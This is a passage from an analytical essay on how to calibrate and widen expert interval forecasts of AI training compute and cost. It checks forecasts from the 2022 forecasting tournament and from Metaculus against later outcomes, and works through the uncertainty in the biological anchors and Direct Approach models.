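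How experts are asked for their intervals also matters. *How To Survey Confidence*, a blog post, cites an experiment in which experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and then said how confident they were in the interval. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which implies a k of only 1.3. A compute expert who chose a range first and then assigned it 90% confidence may need less correction than one who set out to give a 90% interval.

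The groups above are a better guide to the direction of the correction than to its size. Intervals were too narrow in almost every group, so a k of 1 is a poor default for an expert without a track record. A value near 2 is easier to defend if it is given the weight of only a few cases, and even a short record of compute estimates should then be enough to change it.

Another objection is that experts may react to being corrected. Clemen and Lichtendahl quote the statistician Leonard Savage's warning from 1971 that if an expert suspects you of adjusting his judgments, both of you may be on "the escalator to perdition". Suppose the constructed expert learns that readers multiply s by 2.4. To leave them with a factor of 10, the expert would publish a factor of 2.6. Readers who kept the old k would then be as overconfident as if they had never corrected the original intervals. Readers who re-estimated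 k from the new intervals would get 5.8, and the expert would respond by narrowing the next interval further.

Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong counterargument, but believe most experts would prefer to be well calibrated. The danger is smaller for published compute estimates than for a consultant's estimates to a single client, because their many readers apply different corrections or none.

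Experts could also react by learning. In one study that Shirazi describes, people improved their calibration over 11 training sessions of 200 questions each, with feedback after every session. Clemen and Lichtendahl cite a review of five studies that trained people to give intervals. All five found some improvement, but in none did training eliminate overconfidence. If an expert has started to publish wider intervals after being scored, the old k will overcorrect, so recent cases should get more weight in estimating k.

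### Weighting experts by performance

Cooke's classical model weights each expert rather than adjusting their intervals. It scores an expert's statistical accuracy by counting how many true values fall below their 5th percentile, between the 5th and the median, between the median and the 95th, and above the 95th. For a calibrated expert, the expected shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The score is the probability that a calibrated expert would deviate from these shares at least as much as the observed expert did.

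Two hypothetical experts each answer ten questions. The first has zero, five, four and one true values in the four bins, for an accuracy score of 0.68. The second has two, three, two and three, and scores 0.014. The model multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's distributions are, and the product is the expert's weight in a linear pool. Narrowness varies much less between experts than accuracy does, so the first expert would get roughly fifty times the weight of the second, and in practice one expert often gets all the weight.

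Using the stated intervals unchanged also removes most of the incentive for experts to misstate them. An expert who narrows their intervals because they expect the organisers to widen them only loses accuracy, and therefore weight.

Cooke and colleagues tested performance weighting by setting weights on 80% of each study's calibration questions and scoring the result on the rest. It beat equal weighting in 42 of 49 studies on a score that multiplies accuracy by informativeness. Its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting, so the gain came from narrower distributions.

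They also tested whether the differences between experts are just luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the panel's members 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real answers. If skill didn't persist from question to question, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

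The method also improves point estimates. The paper reports a 65% improvement over averaging the experts' medians, but this comes from an error ratio of 1.65, which means the method's errors are about 39% smaller. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights already makes errors about 32% smaller, so most of the benefit comes from asking for distributions and pooling them properly.

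Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, doubt that calibration questions can identify the better experts, because they found less variation between experts than between questions. Nane and Cooke found a similar pattern in the ice-sheet panel, but their calculation can't detect overconfidence. They convert each true value to its percentile in the expert's distribution, and find that differences between questions explain 55% of the variance in these percentiles and differences between experts less than 2%. The calculation compares experts by their average percentile, and an expert whose true values fall equally often at the 1st and 99th percentiles averages 50, just like a perfectly calibrated expert. The panel's best and worst experts by hit rate averaged 41 and 49.

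A stronger criticism is that the weights are unstable. Cooke and colleagues recomputed them for the ice-sheet panel using 13 of the 16 questions at a time. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. The choice of score also matters. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five measures of accuracy on 6,864 estimates from classical-model studies and found that the measures behave differently.

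Performance weighting is well justified when several experts have answered the same calibration questions and at least one of them is well calibrated. A forecaster with only one published interval cannot shift weight to another expert and has to widen the interval instead. Anyone able to assemble a panel on compute would need calibration questions, and questions about training runs whose developers were about to publish their figures would work well.

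## How interval forecasts of AI compute and cost have fared

The widening factors above come mostly from other fields, but a few forecasts of AI compute and cost can now be checked too. The most informative come from a 2022 tournament. Several of the central forecasts were wrong by a factor of five or more, though the size of some errors depends heavily on how one counts the dollars.

### The 2022 tournament

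The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar (2023) report in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) and 89 experts on topics related to existential risk. The participants worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing, and could revise their forecasts until 31 October. For the questions on compute and cost, each person gave a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile.

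*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, includes forecasts on two questions about compute, each answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters. One question asked how much would be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The other asked for the lowest price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor. The superforecasters' median spending forecast for 2024 was $35 million, and their price forecast converts to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The experts' median spending forecast was $60 million, but only a handful of those experts specialised in AI.

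Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar compare these medians with inputs from Ajeya Cotra's model of when the compute for transformative AI would become affordable. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, expected a $1 billion run by 2025 and, after a 2022 update, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

### How far the medians missed

Nobody knows for certain what the most expensive training run of 2024 cost. *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, has a result of $178 million for one year, apparently 2023 or 2024. The tournament asked about the largest run up to the end of 2024, so $178 million is a lower bound in either case. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $390 million by the estimate in the first section. If its training ended in 2024, $390 million is the better figure.

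The tournament's $35 million was therefore too low by 0.7 to 1.0 orders of magnitude. (On the narrowest accounting, GPT-4 cost only $40 million, but no similar figure exists for the larger runs that followed.)

The outcome for FLOP per dollar depends on whether one buys or rents chips. Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for the best available hardware was 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. This uses the purchase price, so it depends on the assumed life of the chip. The tournament asked about retail prices, and by this measure its median forecast was 0.8 orders of magnitude too low.

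Cotra based the figure on rental prices, allowing for bulk discounts and for chips running below peak speed. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, the range in Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, it delivers about 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Cotra's forecast would then be 0.7 orders of magnitude too high, unless developers paid much less than this. At the same rate, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 would have cost about $740 million.

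| Forecast | Value | Estimated outcome | Miss (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, costliest run by end of 2024 | $35 million | $178 million to $390 million | −0.7 to −1.0 |
| Cotra, costliest run by 2025 | $1 billion | $390 million to $740 million | +0.1 to +0.4 |
| Superforecasters, FLOP per dollar, 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.2 × 10¹⁸, by purchase price | −0.8 |
| Cotra, FLOP per dollar, 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 6.8 × 10¹⁷, by rental price | +0.7 |

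Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar concluded in 2023 that Cotra's hardware figure would necessarily prove more accurate than the superforecasters'. That holds only against the purchase-price estimate. The superforecasters' 7 × 10¹⁷ almost exactly matches the rental figure, presumably by luck, since they were forecasting something else.

The post also suggests that bulk discounts explain most of the gap between the two hardware forecasts. The forecasts differ by a factor of 5.4, or 0.73 orders of magnitude. A two- to threefold discount accounts for 0.30 to 0.48 orders of magnitude, or between two fifths and two thirds of the gap.

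Multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar, as Cotra's model does, gives a forecast of compute. The superforecasters' medians imply 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2024, half the 5 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model publicly known at the time. Cotra's inputs imply 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2025, nearly eight times the compute used for Grok 4. The superforecasters' compute forecast is much closer to the outcome than either of the medians behind it because the table's outcomes for cost and FLOP per dollar are inconsistent with each other. A $178 million run at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar would have used 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any known run.

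### Errors about the starting point

Some of these misses came mostly from wrong information about the present. One team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had taken hardware prices from an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than those already available in 2022.

The cost forecasts had a similar problem. Several teams wrote that training costs had levelled off, with one putting them at around $10 million. Another thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and even on the $40 million accounting, its cost had probably passed the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 before the tournament closed.

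Cotra's hardware forecast for 2025 rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar between 2020 and 2022, for three reasons, none of which concerned how fast prices would fall after 2022. A newer chip was two to three times better value, large companies paid a half to a third of the listed rental price, and utilisation had risen from about a third to a half. Together these give a factor of 6 to 13.5, which is enough to account for the whole 9.5-fold increase.

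Widening the interval is a poor way to fix this kind of error. A forecaster who finds that an expert started from an old chip price should correct the price before applying any widening factor.

### The published 90% ranges

The calculations behind the comparison give ranges of $10 million to $70 million for the most expensive training run and 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ for FLOP per dollar. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar call these ranges equivalent to a "90% confidence interval for the median estimate". Read literally, that would make them intervals for the group's opinion, not for the cost of a training run.

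But the label doesn't match how the ranges were built. According to a footnote, the lower end is the median of participants' 5th percentiles and the upper end is the median of their 95th percentiles, so the range is closer to a typical participant's own interval for the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar describe it this way in their second post and warn that it isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's intervals.

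Even on this reading, the range leaves out disagreement within the group. Suppose three forecasters expect costs of $10 million, $35 million and $1 billion, each with a 90% interval that extends a factor of two either way. The medians of their 5th and 95th percentiles are $17.5 million and $70 million, although the third forecaster is nearly certain that the cost will exceed $500 million. A linear pool of their distributions would include that possibility.

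Using the published ranges as stated gives an s of 0.26 for cost and 0.19 for FLOP per dollar. The outcomes of $178 million and 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar then lie about 2.7 and 4.1 standard deviations above the medians. If forecast errors followed a normal distribution with these widths, an outcome at least 4.1 standard deviations above its median would happen about once in 50,000 forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster in late 2022 had expected the most expensive training run to cost $100 million, within a factor of 10. That prior gives a 34% chance of a cost above $178 million. Updating on the superforecasters' $35 million with an s of 0.26 lowers the median to $41 million and the chance to 0.4%. Doubling s before updating gives a median of $54 million and a chance of 9%. The forecaster would have done better to ignore the tournament, but doubling s avoids most of the false certainty.

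### The accuracy review

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The medians may have beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

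The 38 questions cover bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons, AI benchmarks and "other AI progress indicators". The last category could include training cost or hardware prices, but the summary includes no results for either. According to the summary, participants underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million, 1.5 orders of magnitude lower.

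Extending the trend in training costs would not clearly have made the superforecasters more accurate, because the result depends on which trend they chose. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar mention two that participants could have used, a 2018 OpenAI analysis with a doubling time of 3.6 months and a later one with a doubling time of about six months. One team estimated that GPT-3 cost roughly $4.6 million in mid-2020. Doubling every six months from there gives $2.4 billion by the end of 2024, and doubling every 3.6 months gives $150 billion. The slower trend is too high by 0.8 to 1.1 orders of magnitude, and the superforecasters were too low by about as much. The review's result is an average over many questions, several about quantities that barely moved, and it offers little help in choosing between two steep trends.

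### Metaculus on the largest training run

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) opened in January 2021 and asked about several dates. One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A stored copy shows a median forecast of 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, an interquartile range of about 7,700 to 37,000, and a result of 321,000. Those figures would put the result 1.3 orders of magnitude, or 2.5 standard deviations, above the median.

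The forecast range of 7 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is probably shown with a result of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP because of a display error. Another copy shows the same range with a result of 13,500 petaFLOPS-days, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well inside it. The range fits a date around the end of 2021, when the largest known language model had used about that much compute. No known model reached 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP until 2023. So the forecast was most likely a hit, with a median only 0.1 orders of magnitude too high, and the larger result belongs to a later date.

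The forecast for the question's last unresolved date has a much wider middle half, from 7 million to 1.1 billion petaFLOPS-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP. Forecasting closed in March 2025, and the question is due to resolve at the end of 2030. Grok 4's training compute came within 20% of the lower end four months after forecasting closed. If the largest run keeps growing at close to its recent rate, the outcome will be well above the lower end, but the range is so wide that the outcome could still fall almost anywhere inside it.

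Other Metaculus forecasts did worse. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* (2023) collected forecasts of the greatest training compute in future years from the public and a selected panel of professional forecasters. A later tabulation gives the professionals' median for 2025 as 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the public's as 6.6 × 10²⁵. Compared with Grok 4's training compute, these medians were too low by 1.2 and 0.9 orders of magnitude.

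The same tabulation gives median forecasts of 4.1 and 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for the fastest supercomputer of 2025. The leading machine in November 2025 reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so the forecasts were about 0.4 orders of magnitude too high. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a similar split in a separate tournament, with 69 of 111 questions resolved. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated it on compute measures such as the best chip's FLOP per dollar and the total speed of the world's top 500 supercomputers. Prieto notes that most of those supercomputers run numerical simulations and contribute little to AI.

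Forecasters have therefore underestimated spending and compute for the largest AI runs and overestimated general measures of computing hardware. Raising every forecast labelled "compute" would have made the general hardware forecasts less accurate.

### Forecasts of how many models pass a threshold

Other forecasts predict how many models will exceed a compute threshold. One made in 2025 gave a 90% interval of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The fitted median is 178 and s is only 0.14.

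Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Shifting the threshold allows a rough comparison with the other forecast. Epoch AI assumes that the largest run grows 4.6 times a year, so a threshold ten times higher is reached about 1.5 years later. Allowing for 18% yearly growth in the number of models, its projection corresponds to around 260 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, which is in the upper part of the other forecast's interval.

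Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 show far more uncertainty. The conservative scenario has 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and the aggressive one has 528, a ratio of 8.7, compared with 3 for the 90% interval. Epoch AI calls the scenarios plausible extremes and gives them no probabilities, so a forecaster can't derive s from them.

Both forecasts will be difficult to score because they rely on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes a smaller share of the models above a compute threshold as the largest training runs move further beyond it. In May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. If the trend holds, 10²⁵ FLOP will be about four orders of magnitude below the largest run by the end of 2028. Counting all models instead of only notable ones could then change the answer by more than a factor of two, while the 90% interval extends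 only a factor of 1.7 either side of its median.

### What these cases imply about k

Four of the intervals above have both a stated width and a usable outcome. With u defined as before, the logged error divided by the stated s, they give:

| Interval | s | Outcome used | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, costliest run | 0.26 | $178 million | −2.7 |
| Superforecasters, FLOP per dollar | 0.19 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | −4.1 |
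| Metaculus, largest run | 0.51 | 13,500 petaFLOPS-days | +0.2 |
| Metaculus, costliest run | 0.41 | $178 million | −0.4 |

The root mean square is 2.5, close to the 2.4 implied by a 50% hit rate in other fields, but the agreement means little because four independent cases give a 90% range for k of 1.6 to 5.9. Leaving out FLOP per dollar lowers the estimate to 1.6, and replacing the tournament's $178 million with $390 million raises it to 2.9. The Metaculus intervals may also have been easier to get right, because the platform normally displays the last forecast before a question closes, when part of the answer may already be known.

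The cases are not independent either. Two rows of the table share an outcome, and the same group gave both tournament forecasts, which it stopped updating a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The investment boom that followed raised spending on the largest training runs, and with it the compute they used, so forecasts made before the boom tended to miss in the same direction.

The cost of this dependence can be calculated. If every pair of errors has correlation r, then n cases tell us as much about k as

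n / (1 + (n − 1)r²)

independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about two, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth three or four. Asking the same people more questions about the same years therefore adds little. Forecasts made in different years, by people using different sources, would add much more.

Errors in measuring the outcomes also inflate k. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, a question about a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, will resolve on developers' statements if there are any and on Epoch AI's estimates otherwise. If such an estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, it adds 0.29 in quadrature to the measured error. A forecaster whose errors appear to have an s of 0.60 would then have a true s of about 0.53. For narrow intervals like the tournament's, the uncertainty in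 the outcome could exceed the stated s.

Some questions never produce an outcome. In January 2025 Metaculus (2024) annulled a question about a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold on which the community forecast was 90%. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data above that level. Depending on the question's exact terms, the record may have lost a good forecast. As more developers withhold their figures, more questions could end without an outcome.

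If the four cases count as two independent ones, and the starting k of 2 is given the weight of ten cases, k rises to about 2.1. In the constructed example, this lowers the posterior median from 1.8 × 10²⁶ to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

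## Carrying an interval forward in time

A forecast several years ahead needs a growth rate as well as a starting level. On the logarithmic scale, an error in the starting level stays the same size however far ahead the forecast extends, but an error in the growth rate adds to the total error every year.

### The variance of a projection

Let m₀ be the logarithm of today's level and s₀ its standard deviation. Let g be the growth in orders of magnitude per year, with standard deviation s_g. If each year also brings an independent shock with standard deviation s_h, then after t years

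m = m₀ + gt

s² = s₀² + t²s_g² + t s_h²

If a growth estimate is 0.05 too high, the error accumulates every year and reaches 0.5 after ten years. The variance from an uncertain growth rate therefore grows in proportion to t², where t is the number of years. Independent yearly shocks partly cancel, so their variance grows only in proportion to t. If yearly errors have standard deviation σ and any two years' errors have correlation r, the variance after t years is tσ²[1 + (t − 1)r], with r = 1 for a wrong growth rate and r = 0 for independent shocks.

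Shocks can be large even in series that look smooth over a few years. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by an average of 49%, or 0.17 orders of magnitude, a year since 2023. But it was nearly flat through mid-2024, when it was about a quarter of an order of magnitude behind the average trend. It then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The next table uses the inputs that Epoch AI originally chose in 2023 for the Direct Approach, its model of when transformative AI might arrive. The largest training run cost $60 million, and spending grew by 34% to 91.4% a year (an 80% interval). These growth rates are 0.127 and 0.282 orders of magnitude per year, so g is 0.205 and s_g is 0.060. The table also assumes that the $60 million is accurate to within a factor of 3 (s₀ = 0.29) and that s_h is 0.15. Neither assumption comes from Epoch AI.

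| Years ahead | Variance from level | Variance from growth rate | Variance from shocks | s | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.084 (76%) | 0.004 (3%) | 0.023 (20%) | 0.33 | factor of 3.5 |
| 3 | 0.084 (46%) | 0.033 (18%) | 0.068 (37%) | 0.43 | factor of 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.084 (12%) | 0.365 (54%) | 0.225 (33%) | 0.82 | factor of 22 |

Uncertainty about the growth rate exceeds uncertainty about the level once t passes s₀/s_g, which is 4.8 years here. For a forecast of next year's costs, the best use of time is to find out what this year's largest run cost, but knowing that would hardly narrow a ten-year forecast.

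Errors in level and growth are often correlated, but the formula treats them as independent. If a forecaster overestimates the latest run and then fits a trend through it, both the level and the growth rate will be too high. A correlation of ρ between the two errors adds 2tρs₀s_g to the variance.

### From $60 million in 2023 to 2030

Seven years of growth at 0.205 orders of magnitude per year raises $60 million by 1.43 orders of magnitude, to a median of $1.6 billion in 2030. Without shocks, the variance is 0.084 + 49 × 0.00365 = 0.263, so the standard deviation s is 0.51. The 90% interval runs from $0.23 billion to $11 billion, a factor of 7 on either side of the median. Adding the shocks widens it to between $0.14 billion and $19 billion. Without shocks, but with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in level and growth, the factor would be 10.5 instead of 7.

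Epoch AI's published simulation is narrower in two respects. It starts every run from exactly $60 million, and it draws one growth rate per run and applies it to every year, so the only uncertainty in the trend is the t² term. The rate comes from a normal distribution in percentage points, with a mean of 62.7 and a standard deviation of 22.3. Using this distribution makes little difference; the seven-year median becomes $1.8 billion.

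The choice of trend matters much more. In October 2023 Epoch AI changed the growth range to 146% to 246% a year because it decided to follow all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. Starting from the same $60 million, the new range gives a 2030 median of $108 billion and a 90% interval of $16 billion to $710 billion, which lies entirely above the old interval.

Each range describes how precisely the past data determine the slope for one group of models. Neither includes the uncertainty about which group to follow. Evidence for a faster trend was already available in the research behind the original range, which Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar cite. That research also found growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year for machine-learning systems in general from 2009 to 2022. A forecaster who gave each range a 50% chance would have a 90% interval for 2030 of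 about $0.36 billion to $470 billion, before allowing for any limit on what a developer can spend. That interval is very wide, but it represents the two trends known in 2023 more fairly than either range alone.

### Single runs and company budgets

The first few years of these projections can now be checked. For 2025, the original growth range gives a median of $154 million and a 95th percentile of $506 million, while the revised range gives a median of $511 million. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million, so the revised median was very close for that year.

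The revised range looks worse a year later. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. If GPT-4 cost $40 million, the record would be about $400 million. For 2026, the original range gives a 90% interval of $67 million to $900 million, which easily includes $400 million. The revised range gives $410 million to $5.4 billion, which starts just above it.

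The record is only a lower bound, because Costa found no compute figure for any closed 2026 release in his sample, and the database may be missing a larger run. Missing runs may also explain why a tenfold rise in a little over three years, about 2 times a year, is so much slower than the 3.5 times a year that Epoch AI gives for current growth in training costs.

Company-wide spending is easier to find than the cost of a single run, and much larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Comparing these totals with the forecast for a single run would make the forecast look too low by a factor of a hundred or more.

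Most of that money doesn't go to final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion R&D compute budget in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

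Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, of which at least an estimated $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. If, as these shares suggest, 10% to 23% of the $5.93 billion paid for final runs, Anthropic spent roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion on all of them together. Split between several models, this comes to hundreds of millions of dollars each. That agrees only loosely with Poleg's chart, because the shares come from other companies and mostly from earlier years.

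The growth rate of a company's compute budget doesn't apply to the cost of a single training run either. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost of a $60 million run would grow to nearly $1 trillion in seven years.

### Two growth ranges that should not be averaged

Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar compare Epoch AI's original range of 34% to 91.4% with the tournament superforecasters' range of 6.4% to 11%, which they label a 90% interval. On the log scale, the superforecasters' range has a centre of 0.036 and an s of 0.0056, about a tenth of Epoch AI's s of 0.060. Combining the two ranges with the precision-weighted average from the basic update would give the superforecasters 99% of the weight.

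At the combined growth rate of 9% a year, the forecast for 2030 becomes $110 million, with a 90% interval of $36 million to $330 million. Grok 4, in 2025, already cost more than the upper end of that interval.

The superforecasters' s is so small because of how their range of growth rates was calculated. The tournament didn't ask for a growth rate, so Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar inferred the range from the growth between the low ends of the group's 2024 and 2050 ranges and the growth between the high ends. Starting from the 2024 range of $10 million to $70 million, annual growth of 6.4% at the low end and 11% at the high end implies a 2050 range of about $50 million to $1.1 billion.

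Joining low end to low end assumes that a forecaster who is too high about 2024 is too high about 2050 to exactly the same degree. In general, with s₁ and s₂ for the two dates and ρ for the correlation between their errors,

t²s_g² = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

Here s₁ is 0.26, s₂ is 0.40 and t is 26 years. The published range corresponds to ρ = 1. If growth errors are instead independent of errors in the 2024 level, s_g is 0.012 and the 90% range for growth is 4% to 14%. If the errors for the two dates are unrelated, s_g is 0.018 and the range is 1% to 17%.

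Even the widest of these leaves the superforecasters with 92% of the weight, so correcting the width is not enough. The two ranges describe different quantities. The superforecasters' 8.7% is an average over 26 years, while Epoch AI extrapolated recent growth and applied a separate cap on spending to limit it later. Growth of 60% a year for 4.6 years, followed by no growth until 2050, would be consistent with both ranges. One tournament team expected costs to level off after 2030.

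The published range would be too narrow even for a 26-year average. Yearly shocks of 0.15 alone would give that average a standard deviation of 0.15/√26 = 0.029, five times the s that the range implies.

A forecaster interested in 2030 should therefore compare forecasts for 2030. The tournament asked about that year directly, and using those answers would avoid having to infer 2030 values from forecasts for 2050. If only the growth rates are available, a linear pool of the two projections is safer than an average. With the widest version of the superforecasters' range, the pool has a median of $300 million and a 90% interval of $42 million to $7.4 billion.

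### Products of uncertain inputs

The Direct Approach and Cotra's biological anchors model both use spending as one input among several. In each, developers can train transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) once

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress > compute requirement

Algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The requirement is the compute needed with the methods of a fixed base year. Cotra derives it from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the computation performed by all of evolution. Epoch AI derives it from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its size and training data.

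If i, f, a and r are the logarithms of spending, FLOP per dollar, algorithmic progress and the requirement, the condition is i + f + a − r > 0. If the inputs are independent, the variance of i + f + a − r is the sum of all four variances, because subtracting r adds as much variance as adding it would.

In the Direct Approach, r dominates. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* describes the approach as a game in which a judge reads text and tries to decide whether a human scientist or a model wrote it. A better model takes the judge longer to identify. Epoch AI's internal poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length of text a transformative model would have to sustain before a human judge could identify it. A second factor, with a median of 53, accounts for human judges being slower than an ideal one. Dividing the token count by this factor gives about 400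 tokens for an ideal judge, with an s of 1.07.

The scaling law magnifies this uncertainty. An ideal judge gains evidence with each token at a rate equal to the model's excess error, so doubling the length of convincing text requires halving that error. Under the scaling law, the error falls with the model's size to the power 0.34 and with the data to the power 0.28. When a developer divides compute optimally between the two, the error falls with compute to the power 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28) = 0.154. The compute required therefore rises with the 6.5th power of the number of tokens, and an s of 1.07 for tokens becomes about 7 for compute.

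Epoch AI regards the result as an upper bound and narrows the distribution to 5/7 of its width around 10²⁵ FLOP, which leaves an s of about 5. It also lowers the probability of small requirements, because runs of that size haven't produced transformative AI. Spending in 2030 has an s of 0.51, so it contributes about 1% as much variance as the requirement. Convergence Analysis varied the two inputs to the requirement that were set by judgment and found the forecast fairly sensitive to both.

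Correlation between inputs changes the spread, in either direction. For two inputs the variance of the sum is

s² = s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂

Suppose spending and FLOP per dollar each have an s of 0.5. The s of their product, total compute, is 0.71 if they are independent, 0.87 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.50 at ρ = −0.5. A negative correlation seems plausible over a few years, because a spending boom can push up chip prices. Some tournament teams also expected cheaper compute to hold spending down. Over decades, high spending might pay for better chips and make the correlation positive.

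Epoch AI samples these inputs separately. It acknowledges that such models can produce wider distributions than models that represent the economic links between inputs, and can overstate the chance of very late arrival.

Denain and Wu handle a similar problem by drawing one utilisation rate and one price per chip-hour in each round of their simulation and applying both to every model. Their ranges for pre-training imply a combined s of 0.19, or a factor of 2 either way. Because the errors are shared, the total cost of ten equally expensive models is just as uncertain as the cost of one. With separate draws for each model, the errors would partly cancel and the total would seem accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

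### Swapping in the tournament's inputs

Both models have been rerun with the tournament's forecasts in place of the original inputs. For the biological anchors model, Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar found that using the superforecasters' medians moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050, Cotra's 2020 estimate, to about 2090. The probability of affordable compute by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%.

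| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The first row accounts for more of the change than any other input. Ignoring limits on spending, Cotra's values in the first two rows add 0.24 orders of magnitude a year to the compute a developer can buy, and the superforecasters' values add 0.11. The superforecasters also started 2.2 orders of magnitude lower, so the gap reaches 5.4 orders of magnitude by 2050. Their faster algorithmic progress offsets 0.9 to 2.6 of those orders of magnitude, but that estimate comes from a question about image classification, where Cotra expected faster gains than on a transformative task.

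The move to 2090 is slightly exaggerated because Cotra's stated median of 2050 corresponds to a 46% probability in her model, not 50%. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, so it reaches 46% in about 2083.

The same exercise on the original Direct Approach moved the median from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, and to 2052 with the experts'. Spending growth again had the largest effect, even though it contributes little to the variance, because the median date depends on how fast the inputs close the gap to the requirement. Suppose the gap is eight orders of magnitude and the inputs together gain 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, which puts the median date 13 years away. The superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithms lower the combined rate by about 0.36, so the same gap takes 33 years to close. By contrast, starting from $35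 million instead of $60 million delays the median date by less than six months at the original rate.

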